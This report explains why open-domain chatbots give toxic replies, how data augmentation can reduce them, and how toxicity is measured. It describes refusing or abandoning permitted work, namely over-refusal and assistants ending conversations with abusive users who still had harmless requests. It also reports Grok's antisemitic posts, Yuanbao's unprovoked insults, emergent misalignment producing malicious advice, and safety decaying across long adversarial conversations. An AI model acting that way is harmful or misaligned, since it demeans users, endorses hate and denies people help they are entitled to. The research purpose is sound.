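# Toxic replies from open-domain chatbots and data augmentation as a remedy

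## What open-domain chatbots, toxicity and data augmentation are

An open-domain chatbot is a computer program that converses on any subject the user raises. It learns to do this from very large collections of human writing, much of it from public internet forums. Some of its replies are rude, demeaning or hateful, or endorse a hateful remark the user has just made. Data augmentation is one family of remedies, in which developers change the chatbot's training examples or add new ones so that it has better replies to imitate.

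### Open-domain chatbots

A task-oriented dialogue system serves one purpose, such as booking a flight, and keeps to that subject. An open-domain system has no such limit, and people often use it with no goal beyond enjoying the conversation, as *Open-domain Dialogue Generation* (Kann, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) notes. Task-oriented systems typically have separate components for understanding the request, tracking the state of the conversation and managing the dialogue, according to *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), while the open-domain chatbots covered in this report are mostly single neural networks. These networks take in the conversation so far (the context) and produce the next message (the reply).

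Some chatbots choose their replies from a set of human-written messages. Kann and colleagues consider these chatbots relatively safe because developers can filter the messages. A generative chatbot composes each reply as it goes, so developers have no fixed set of replies to check.

Much of the research on toxic replies used a few generative chatbots from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft's DialoGPT, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe in *DialoGPT*, learned from 147 million conversation-like exchanges on the forum site Reddit. Its developers released the model but held back the code for generating replies because of "occasional toxic outputs". Facebook's BlenderBot followed a year later in three sizes, from 90 million to 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) published both the models and the code in *Recipes for building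 an open-domain chatbot*. These two systems appear so often in the literature in large part because their models were public, so other researchers could probe them and train them further.

The research chatbots are obsolete as products, and their successors are general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Large language models now serve for both open-domain and task-oriented dialogue, and *A Survey on Recent Advances in LLM-Based Multi-turn Dialogue Systems* (Yi, Ouyang et al., 2024) treats the two together. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companion apps, which offer a persistent character and a continuing relationship, from assistants, which answer a question and end the session. But people also use assistants for company. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie,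 2026) reports that a third of 15- to 22-year-olds in Germany use AI as an emotional companion or have done so.

### How training makes a chatbot imitate

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on a very large general corpus. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot was pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, according to *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a study from the same laboratory. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set. BlenderBot's developers chose conversations in which paid crowdworkers had displayed personality, empathy and knowledge.

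General assistants also go through preference training. People, or a model in their place, compare two replies to the same context, and the developers adjust the assistant to make the preferred reply more probable and the other less probable. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists this among the current ways of reducing toxicity, but notes that the comparison data come mostly from a small set of languages. DialoGPT and the first BlenderBot did not go through preference training, so the effect of their training examples is easier to see.

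Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning minimise the same quantity. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, the next-token loss:

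L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the context, y_t is the token at position t of the reply in the training data, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. L is zero if the model gives every token in the reply a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower values mean better predictions.

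An invented example shows why minimising L produces imitation. Suppose a training set contains ten copies of a context in which somebody calls an absent man ugly. In seven the reply agrees, and in three it objects. Treat each reply as a single token, and let p be the probability that the model gives to agreement. The average loss is then −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of about 0.61 at p = 0.7, the proportion in the data. A model that agreed only one time in ten would have a loss of about 1.64, so training would push it back towards agreeing. Its perplexity would also be worse, at 5.2 against 1.8. If the trained chatbot always output its most probable reply, it would agree every time.

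The training objective L rewards the model for producing whatever reply is in the training data, kind or cruel. This makes data augmentation a plausible remedy, because if a different reply is put in the same place, the same objective rewards the model for producing that one instead.

### What counts as a toxic reply

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free text-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted this wording in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. They warned that judgements of toxicity depend on who is judging and on their cultural background,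 and that the definition misses some harms, such as stereotypes that show up only across many individually harmless sentences.

The part of the definition about leaving a discussion is weaker than its wide use suggests. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Evidently toxic text keeps some readers engaged even though it drives others away. The definition is still used mainly because so many results depend on it, and it will remain in use after the service closes, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* schedules for 31 December 2026.

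Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, and it does not require swearing. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected replies to Reddit threads for *Just Say No* and found swear words or similar terms in 66% of the offensive replies by Reddit users, but in only 3% of DialoGPT's.

A chatbot can be toxic by insulting someone or by agreeing with someone else's insult. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) call the first the "instigator (Tay) effect", after the chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 over its offensive messages. They call the second the "yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", after a 1960s program that reflected its users' own phrases back to them.

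Agreement with an offensive message is harder to detect because the offensive words are in someone else's message. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I think so", which is harmless by itself but offensive as a reply to a claim that all members of a race are violent. In the data of Baheti and colleagues, 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment were themselves labelled offensive by human judges. This report therefore also counts such agreement as toxic.

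Toxicity in this sense does not include dangerous instructions, which can be politely worded. A sneering refusal to explain how to build a weapon is toxic, even though it gives no dangerous information. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, lists hate, violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons separately among its twelve hazard categories. Dinan and colleagues also treat unsafe advice, for instance on mixing alcohol with painkillers, as a separate category. Preventing such advice takes knowledge of medicine or chemistry, which a chatbot does not gain by learning to be polite.

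### Data augmentation, shown on one exchange

Data augmentation means changing or adding training examples, by rule, by human effort or with a model, instead of only collecting more natural ones. The term was in use before it was applied to chatbots. People who train classifiers (models that sort texts into categories) often lack examples of the rarer category, so they create some by paraphrasing a text or by translating it into another language and back. *ToxiGAN* (2026) augments data for classifiers that detect toxicity by generating more toxic text. Chatbots imitate their training examples, so their developers usually want more examples of good replies instead, especially where a bad reply is likely.

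They first have to find those places, usually with a safety classifier, a model that labels a message as toxic or acceptable. A two-stage system instead leaves the training data unchanged and runs such a classifier alongside the finished chatbot, where it checks messages and substitutes a harmless reply when it detects a problem. Xu and colleagues note that this system needs more computing power, is more complicated to share, and lets anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot leave the classifier out. Behavior learned in training is stored in the chatbot's own parameters, so it is included in the download.

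In a mild example from Xu and colleagues, somebody swears and calls a man ugly, and the reply is "So are you!" The table shows what the main treatments do with this exchange. The newly written reply is invented for illustration.

| Treatment | What the model trains on afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | The remark about the man, followed by "So are you!" |
| Exchange removed | Nothing |
| Reply replaced | The same remark, followed by a stock offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding |
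| New safe reply written | The same remark, followed by a reply composed for it, such as "That's a bit harsh. Did he do something to you?" |
| Identity word swapped | The original exchange, plus a copy in which the remark is about a woman |
| Toxicity label attached | The original exchange, with a marker for "unsafe" added to the context |

Removal is filtering rather than augmentation, and serves as the baseline that augmentation has to beat. It removes bad replies without adding better ones. Users will still make rude remarks, and a chatbot trained without any has no example of how to answer them. Xu and colleagues also worry that such a chatbot might just repeat the insult, because their models often copied from the input.

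Replacing a toxic reply in the training data gives the model another answer to learn. One option is a non sequitur, a stock reply that changes the subject. Training on enough of these examples makes a change of subject the model's likely response to abuse. A rule can apply the stock reply to millions of examples with little effort, but every insult then gets much the same treatment. A newly written reply can respond to what the person said. Writing it takes human labour unless a language model does it, in which case the result is synthetic data.

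Swapping identity words, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, has a different purpose. It is meant to make the chatbot respond in the same way whether a remark concerns a man or a woman. In this exchange, it makes the chatbot equally rude in both cases without reducing the rudeness.

Labeling a reply changes what the model learns from it without changing the reply's text. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, a safety classifier marks every training example as safe or unsafe, and the model learns which kind of reply goes with each marker. Toxic examples stay in the data to teach the model what the "unsafe" marker means. Once the chatbot is in use, the developers fix the marker to "safe".

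### What a remedy has to achieve

A remedy has to pass three tests: toxic replies become rarer, the chatbot stays useful, and no group of people fares worse than before.

A remedy for toxic replies must also make them rarer in conversations with hostile users. A provoked conversation is one in which a person or a model tries to make the chatbot say something toxic. Xu and colleagues kept 180 of them as a fixed test and asked three people to judge each chatbot's replies. The OK rate is the share of replies that the judges find acceptable. Calm conversation can make a chatbot look safer than it is under provocation. On everyday small talk, a safety classifier flagged 8.1% of the replies from a model that had only been pretrained on Reddit, and 1.8% after fine-tuning turned it into BlenderBot. Under provocation, the fine-tuned model did no better than the pretrained one, with an OK rate of 55%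 against 57.2%.

Usefulness has to be tested separately from safety, because a chatbot can be safe by saying almost nothing. A chatbot that answered every message with "I don't know how to respond" would offend nobody, as Xu and colleagues point out, but few people would talk to it for long. So they also showed judges conversations from two chatbots and asked which chatbot the judges would rather have a long conversation with. A chatbot can also fail less obviously through over-refusal, which means declining or dodging a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it might change the subject when a user calls his own cooking disgusting.

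A safety classifier can harm particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's early evaluations the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. If a developer used such a classifier to choose which replies to replace, the chatbot would learn to change the subject whenever a user mentioned being gay, and counting toxic replies would not reveal the problem. Dan and colleagues see a similar risk for dialects. Removing toxic text from the training data is no safer. When Welbl and colleagues filtered a web corpus by toxicity score and trained language models on what remained, toxicity fell, but the models became worse at predicting text, especially text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

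## How a chatbot comes to give toxic replies

A chatbot can learn to give toxic replies from its pretraining text or from later fine-tuning. Instructions from a developer or user, or a long conversation, can also lead to them. Data augmentation directly changes only the training examples, so how much it can help depends partly on which of these caused the toxic reply.

### Imitation of the training text

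If training makes a model reproduce the proportions in its data, a chatbot pretrained on Reddit should be about as toxic as Reddit. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this. They took 2,000 Reddit conversations from outside the training data and had several models write the next message. They then checked the models' messages, and messages by Reddit users, with a safety classifier and a list of offensive words.

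| Writer of the reply | Flagged by the classifier | Containing a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| Model pretrained on Reddit | 19.3% | 4.9% |
| The same model after polite fine-tuning (BlenderBot) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DialoGPT | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, a general language model trained on web text | 8.0% | 5.7% |

According to the classifier, the pretrained model was slightly more toxic than the people it learned from. This may be because the model searched for a highly probable reply instead of drawing one at random, which can exaggerate whatever is most common in the data. But the gap is under three percentage points, and classifier errors could also explain it.

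Fine-tuning on polite conversations roughly halved the rate of toxic replies, but it remained well above the rate in those conversations. In one of the fine-tuning sets, whose writers were told to avoid toxic language, the classifier flagged 3.9% of messages. The comparison is loose, because Reddit conversations invite ruder replies than small talk does. Still, much of the remaining toxicity probably comes from pretraining.

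Although DialoGPT's developers had filtered offensive material out of the Reddit data, and its replies hardly ever contained a listed word, the classifier flagged its replies more often than any other model's. The rate also depended on the minimum reply length, a setting unrelated to training. When Xu and colleagues required at least 20 tokens, the rate fell to 10.0% on Reddit conversations but rose from 4.4% to 7.9% on small talk. These percentages are therefore a rough guide to what a model has learned, and small differences between models mean little.

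Xu and colleagues compared two ways of cleaning toxic text from training data, using smaller models of 400 million parameters. In one version, they removed every author with more than 12% of posts flagged, which discarded 70% of the examples. In the other, they removed individual flagged exchanges, which discarded only 30% but produced the safer model. They conclude that many otherwise civil people are occasionally toxic, and that this is enough to affect what a model learns. This makes the data harder to clean than if a few hateful users had written most of the toxic text.

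### Agreement with offensive remarks

A model trained on Reddit also learns when people agree with each other. For their dataset ToxiChat, Baheti and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit threads and had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a much larger general language model from OpenAI, add a reply to each. They sampled half of the threads at random and chose the other half because a classifier flagged the last comment as offensive. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each message was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier ones.

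Among the Reddit users, 42% of replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. An automatic count over 5 million threads showed a similar threefold difference. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, leaving those who share the opinion to reply. If so, the data leave out the readers who didn't reply. A chatbot has to answer every message, but its examples of replies to offensive comments come disproportionately from people who agreed with them.

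Both models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, agreeing with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones. These figures are uncertain because the crowdworkers often disagreed about what counted as agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency). Most of the offensive replies were direct insults rather than agreement with offensive comments, and the models insulted individuals more often than demographic groups.

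DialoGPT's insults rarely contained swear words, so a filter using a list of 378 offensive words and phrases would have caught only six of its 179 offensive replies. Its developers had removed offensive phrases from its training data, which seems to be why it learned to be offensive without using them. The same list matched about 40% of the offensive replies from GPT-3, whose developers had not filtered its data in the same way.

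Baheti and colleagues then fine-tuned DialoGPT on Reddit replies that their classifiers had labelled as both safe and neutral, meaning that the reply took no side. Human judges compared several models on 250 offensive threads:

| Model | Replies agreeing with the offensive comment | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 18.4% |
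| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning reduced agreeing replies by 19% (10 fewer replies) and offensive replies by 29% (19 fewer). The drop in agreement is small enough that chance could explain it.

BlenderBot was the least offensive of the models but agreed the most with offensive remarks, often with an opening such as "I know right?" Its fine-tuning on friendly, empathetic conversation probably contributed to both results. Baheti and colleagues also fine-tuned DialoGPT on safe replies without requiring them to be neutral. By an automatic count, offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Training a chatbot to be nice does not teach it to object to hateful remarks, because a pleasant answer to one often expresses agreement.

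Natural data contain few replies that object to the previous comment. Baheti and colleagues searched their 5 million threads for replies that clearly disagreed, found only about 10,000, and left disagreement out of the experiment. Their classifier was strict and poor at recognising disagreement, so the true number is higher. Even so, the shortage is a strong reason to write such replies on purpose.

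### Learning from users after release

DialoGPT and BlenderBot finished training before the public talked to them, but Microsoft's Tay kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Xu and colleagues cite Tay to argue that developers should expect attacks on any chatbot that learns from its users. People who want to corrupt such a chatbot can give it bad examples in conversation.

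A chatbot that imitates its users can learn toxic language even if nobody deliberately attacks it. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot called Cleverbot as with another person, and others suggesting that one in ten conversations with chatbots may contain unprovoked abuse. Fixing the chatbot's parameters at release prevents it from learning from these conversations, but the problem returns if the developers later train it on conversation logs.

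### Instructions and personas

Developers also steer a finished chatbot with a system prompt, written instructions that it receives before the user's first message. Changing these instructions can quickly make a chatbot toxic without further training.

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and violent messages on the social network X, including praise of Hitler, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. xAI traced the posts to a software update that had restored discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

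In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI says that experiments narrowed the cause to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing. This is much the same failure as the agreement in ToxiChat, except that here an instruction strengthened it.

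Musk put some of the blame on the foundation model. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The company said that the underlying model was not the cause. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content of the posts must have come from the model's training or from the users' own posts, and the instructions made the model more likely to produce it. xAI's statement includes no results from its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training, the users' posts and the instructions each contributed.

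Users can give such instructions too. In March 2026, people on X asked Grok for "vulgar" comments about football clubs. It responded with posts about fatal disasters, and falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, which killed 97 of them. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", according to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters sickening, says government*. Vurley (2026) reported in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* that X had opened an investigation.

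A short instruction can have such a large effect because the model has already learned how rude and hateful people write. Research on fine-tuning has located part of this knowledge inside the model.

### Narrow fine-tuning that changes the whole character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

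In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Their measure counts answers that show malicious intent towards people or promote illegal or unethical acts, so it overlaps with toxicity but also covers politely worded answers.

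To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a very large number of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 that had risen most, out of 2.1 million. They then tested whether each one affected behavior by adding it to the model's internal state during writing:

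h′ = h + α d

Here h is the state at one layer of the network, d is the direction of the feature, and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

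Wang and colleagues explain the result through the training loss. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and a model must learn to write like all of them to predict it. Fine-tuning on bad advice then favours any change that makes bad advice more probable. Strengthening a malicious character is one such change, and it also affects how the model answers everything else.

Misalignment depends partly on the proportion of bad training examples. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once three quarters of the examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed every behavioral test, so a developer who relied on such tests alone could miss the early stages.

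Wang and colleagues reversed the damage with little data. They took the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, in 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The paper variously gives the number of examples needed as 120, 200 and "a few hundred", all far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the problem.

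The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some behaviors had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light fine-tuning would remove other kinds of misbehavior. Toxicity absorbed from over a billion Reddit messages may well be harder to remove than a character strengthened by brief fine-tuning.

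In a later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary human writing can cause the same shift. Fine-tuning four openly available models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features responsible for the misalignment, and found stories about villains, texts about domination and control, and a good deal of sarcastic opinion writing.

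Training on these documents caused little misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up to 1,000 of them, paired each with a suitable question, and fine-tuned three of the models on the result. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case nearly a third were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, up to 10.8% of the answers were misaligned, with only 5% incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents had a weaker effect, so the subject matter contributed. The experiment does not show whether the rest of the effect came from the question-and-answer form or from the language model's phrasing.

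This is compatible with the evidence on imitation, where human writing was clearly enough to make a chatbot toxic. BlenderBot learned from an enormous number of Reddit threads, which are already conversations. Vetter and colleagues used at most a thousand documents, largely blog posts and descriptions of fictional characters, which are not replies to anyone. For data augmentation, this likely means that a small number of synthetic replies can change a chatbot's character considerably, which makes them useful for repair but also makes mistakes in them harmful.

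### Long and hostile conversations

Some toxic replies are unprovoked. In January 2026 Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, told a user who wanted help with code to "get lost", as The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported. Tencent checked its logs and confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the insult, according to EyeShenzhen (2026). The next month, another user tried several times to adjust a New Year's greeting, and Yuanbao replaced it with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent blamed "abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions", in the words of TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). That explains little about the cause, but there is other evidence that long conversations are riskier.

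Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots in 14-turn conversations. In their statistical model, the odds of an unacceptable reply rose by about 15% with each further message. They believe the crowdworkers were discovering each chatbot's weak points. The chatbot's earlier replies may also have contributed, because they become part of the context for its later ones.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, offer some evidence for the second explanation. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate safety classifier judged every message. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives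 at every step and continued the conversation from each. For long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

| Point in the conversation | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Sixth reply | 38–61% |
| Fifty-first reply | 15–44% |

Over time, the classifier judged more and more of the simulated user's messages to be safe, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the context and make further ones more likely. They also point out that a user can press for the same thing in a message that looks harmless, and that their design cannot separate the possible causes. The study concerns dangerous information, not toxicity in the sense used here. A rude reply could plausibly make further rude replies more likely, but the experiment did not test this.

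In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants reply to hostile users with harmless requests. Over five turns, the user asked for help with a task such as coding or planning, then became frustrated, insulting and finally abusive. The researchers tested eight assistants, in the versions available in July 2026, on 48 such conversations each, in English and Chinese. Three language models judged the replies, and people checked a sample.

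By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over, without offering to resume, in 24 of its 48 conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did. But an assistant can remain available without helping. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 final replies but worked on a task in only seven of them, while Grok 4.5 worked on a task in 44.

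Of these endings, 62 came in the fifth and last turn, four in the fourth, and none in the first three, so a test that stopped after one or two insults would have missed them. Guey and colleagues did not record whether an assistant insulted the user back, so their results do not measure how often assistants give toxic replies. They do show that abuse can make an assistant less useful even when the request is harmless.

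## How toxic replies are counted

To measure a chatbot's toxicity, researchers usually choose a set of contexts, have the chatbot write one or more replies to each, and score every reply with a classifier or human judges. They then set a threshold above which a reply counts as toxic, and report a rate. Any of these choices can change the rate as much as a remedy does, so two published rates are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices.

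### Twenty-five attempts at each prompt

A widely copied version of this procedure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1, and split each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The continuation counts as toxic if Perspective API scores it 0.5 or higher.

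A language model can draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a different continuation every time. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt and summarised the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25. With N prompts, and s_ij as the score of continuation j for prompt i:

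Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j s_ij

Probability of toxicity = (number of prompts with max_j s_ij ≥ 0.5) / N

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%.

The 48% is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, so it does not mean that half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If every continuation had a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. By the same formula, a rate of only 2.6% per continuation would give 48%.

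This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally risky. If one prompt in a hundred always led to toxic text and the others never did, the average rate would still be 1%, but the probability of toxicity would be 1% instead of 22%. GPT-2's average rate was therefore at least 2.6% and may have been much higher.

*Aya Model* (2024), which applies both measures to a multilingual language model, points out that they rise with the number of continuations. This affects even the original comparison of remedies. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes. PPLM produced toxic text for 17% of the non-toxic prompts, against 23% for a version of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text. With 25 continuations, PPLM's figure could have been between 17% and about 37%, depending on how the risk was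 spread over the prompts. The experiment therefore does not settle which method was better.

A simpler measure, the toxic fraction, is the share of all continuations that are toxic. It does not rise just because researchers sample more continuations. It is also closer to what a single user would experience, while the maximum matters more to a company whose chatbot answers millions of people.

None of these measures penalises a chatbot for not replying. Perspective API cannot score an empty text, so *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model from Google, gives an empty continuation a toxicity score of zero and compares it to a chatbot's refusal to respond.

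Studies of BlenderBot and DialoGPT mostly report the share of replies that are toxic. These chatbots usually write with beam search, which extends several highly probable partial replies and then picks the highest-scoring one. This gives the same reply to a prompt every time, so generating 25 replies to it would add no information.

### Toxic replies to harmless messages

In one of the largest such counts, Si and colleagues sampled a million comments from Reddit and another million from /pol/, a political board on the forum 4chan that is known for its toxicity. They sent each comment to a chatbot as the only message in a conversation, and used Perspective API to score both the message and the reply. These are the results for the smallest BlenderBot on the 4chan comments:

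| | Toxic reply | Harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic message | 3.17% | 24.98% |
| Harmless message | 5.21% | 66.64% |

All four percentages are shares of the whole set of exchanges. Toxic replies made up 3.17% + 5.21% = 8.38% of the exchanges, so harmless messages caused 5.21 / 8.38 = 62% of the toxic replies. The paper's summary loosely describes the 5.21% as that share.

Toxic messages were still more likely to get a toxic reply. They made up 28.15% of the exchanges and got a toxic reply 11.3% of the time (3.17 / 28.15), compared with 7.3% for harmless messages (5.21 / 71.85). Harmless messages accounted for most of the toxic replies because there were so many more of them. Blocking only toxic messages from users would have left most of this chatbot's toxic replies in place.

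The pattern does not hold for TwitterBot, a larger model fine-tuned on Twitter conversations. TwitterBot gave toxic replies to 15.3% of the toxic messages and only 3.7% of the harmless ones. Harmless messages accounted for 38% of its toxic replies.

"Harmless" here means only that the message scored below 0.5. Some of these messages were pointed, such as "Would you party with a Jew?", which scored 0.35. Others were bland, such as "What was their conversation about?", to which BlenderBot answered that "it was about how you are a bad person". Many of the harmless messages that led to toxic replies were questions, and common subjects were politics, race and gender.

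Si and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harmless 4chan messages that had drawn toxic replies from TwitterBot, and used it to generate 3,000 new messages. Harmless messages followed by toxic replies made up 23.5% of TwitterBot's exchanges with the new messages, up from 2.7% with the original comments. The new messages also drew toxic replies from three chatbots that had not been used to create them, with shares of 3.3% for the medium BlenderBot, 6.7% for the large one and 8.3% for DialoGPT.

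By comparison, the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* rarely led these three chatbots to give toxic replies. Toxic prompts did so 1.1% to 5.3% of the time, and non-toxic prompts at most 0.23%. The prompts are half-sentences for a model to complete, but a chatbot treats them as messages to answer. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe in conversation.

### Errors in the scores

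To check Perspective API, three of the authors labelled 950 messages and replies by hand. They report 92.9% agreement with the API. But only 53% of the texts it flagged were toxic by their labels (a precision of 0.53), and it caught 64% of the texts they labelled toxic (a recall of 0.64).

Agreement could be high even though precision was low because toxic texts were rare. The three figures imply that the authors labelled roughly 73 of the 950 texts as toxic and that the API flagged about 88, 47 of them correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with the authors on about 92% of the texts.

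False alarms also make a remedy look less effective than it is. Suppose a classifier catches 64% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a remedy halves the true rate of toxic replies from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate falls only from about 2.3% to 1.6%, so the remedy seems to remove less than a third of them.

Published rates can't simply be corrected for such errors, because the errors vary too much between kinds of text. In the hand-labelled sample, the API wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the harmless texts. On messages from Reddit's "funny" forum, it flagged only 1.3% of all the small BlenderBot's replies, so its false alarm rate there must have been much lower. Gehman and colleagues also found a difference between human and machine writing. Their own judgements agreed with the API's on 88 of 100 web documents, but on only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2, and such studies measure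 machine writing.

A different classifier can change the ranking of chatbots. Si and colleagues also scored replies with a safety classifier built for dialogue. Its precision was higher, at 0.78, but it caught only about a quarter of the toxic texts. On the 3,000 messages written by GPT-2, Perspective API labelled 8.3% of DialoGPT's replies as toxic, compared with 6.7% of the large BlenderBot's. The dialogue classifier reversed the order, with 3.7% for DialoGPT and 5.8% for BlenderBot.

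The usual threshold of 0.5 has no firm justification either. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.5 means an even chance that a text is toxic. Where only 5% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.5 would mean a chance of about 5%, and a score of 0.9 about 32%, assuming that toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's collection. Some studies use a threshold of 0.7 instead, and many do not report theirs.

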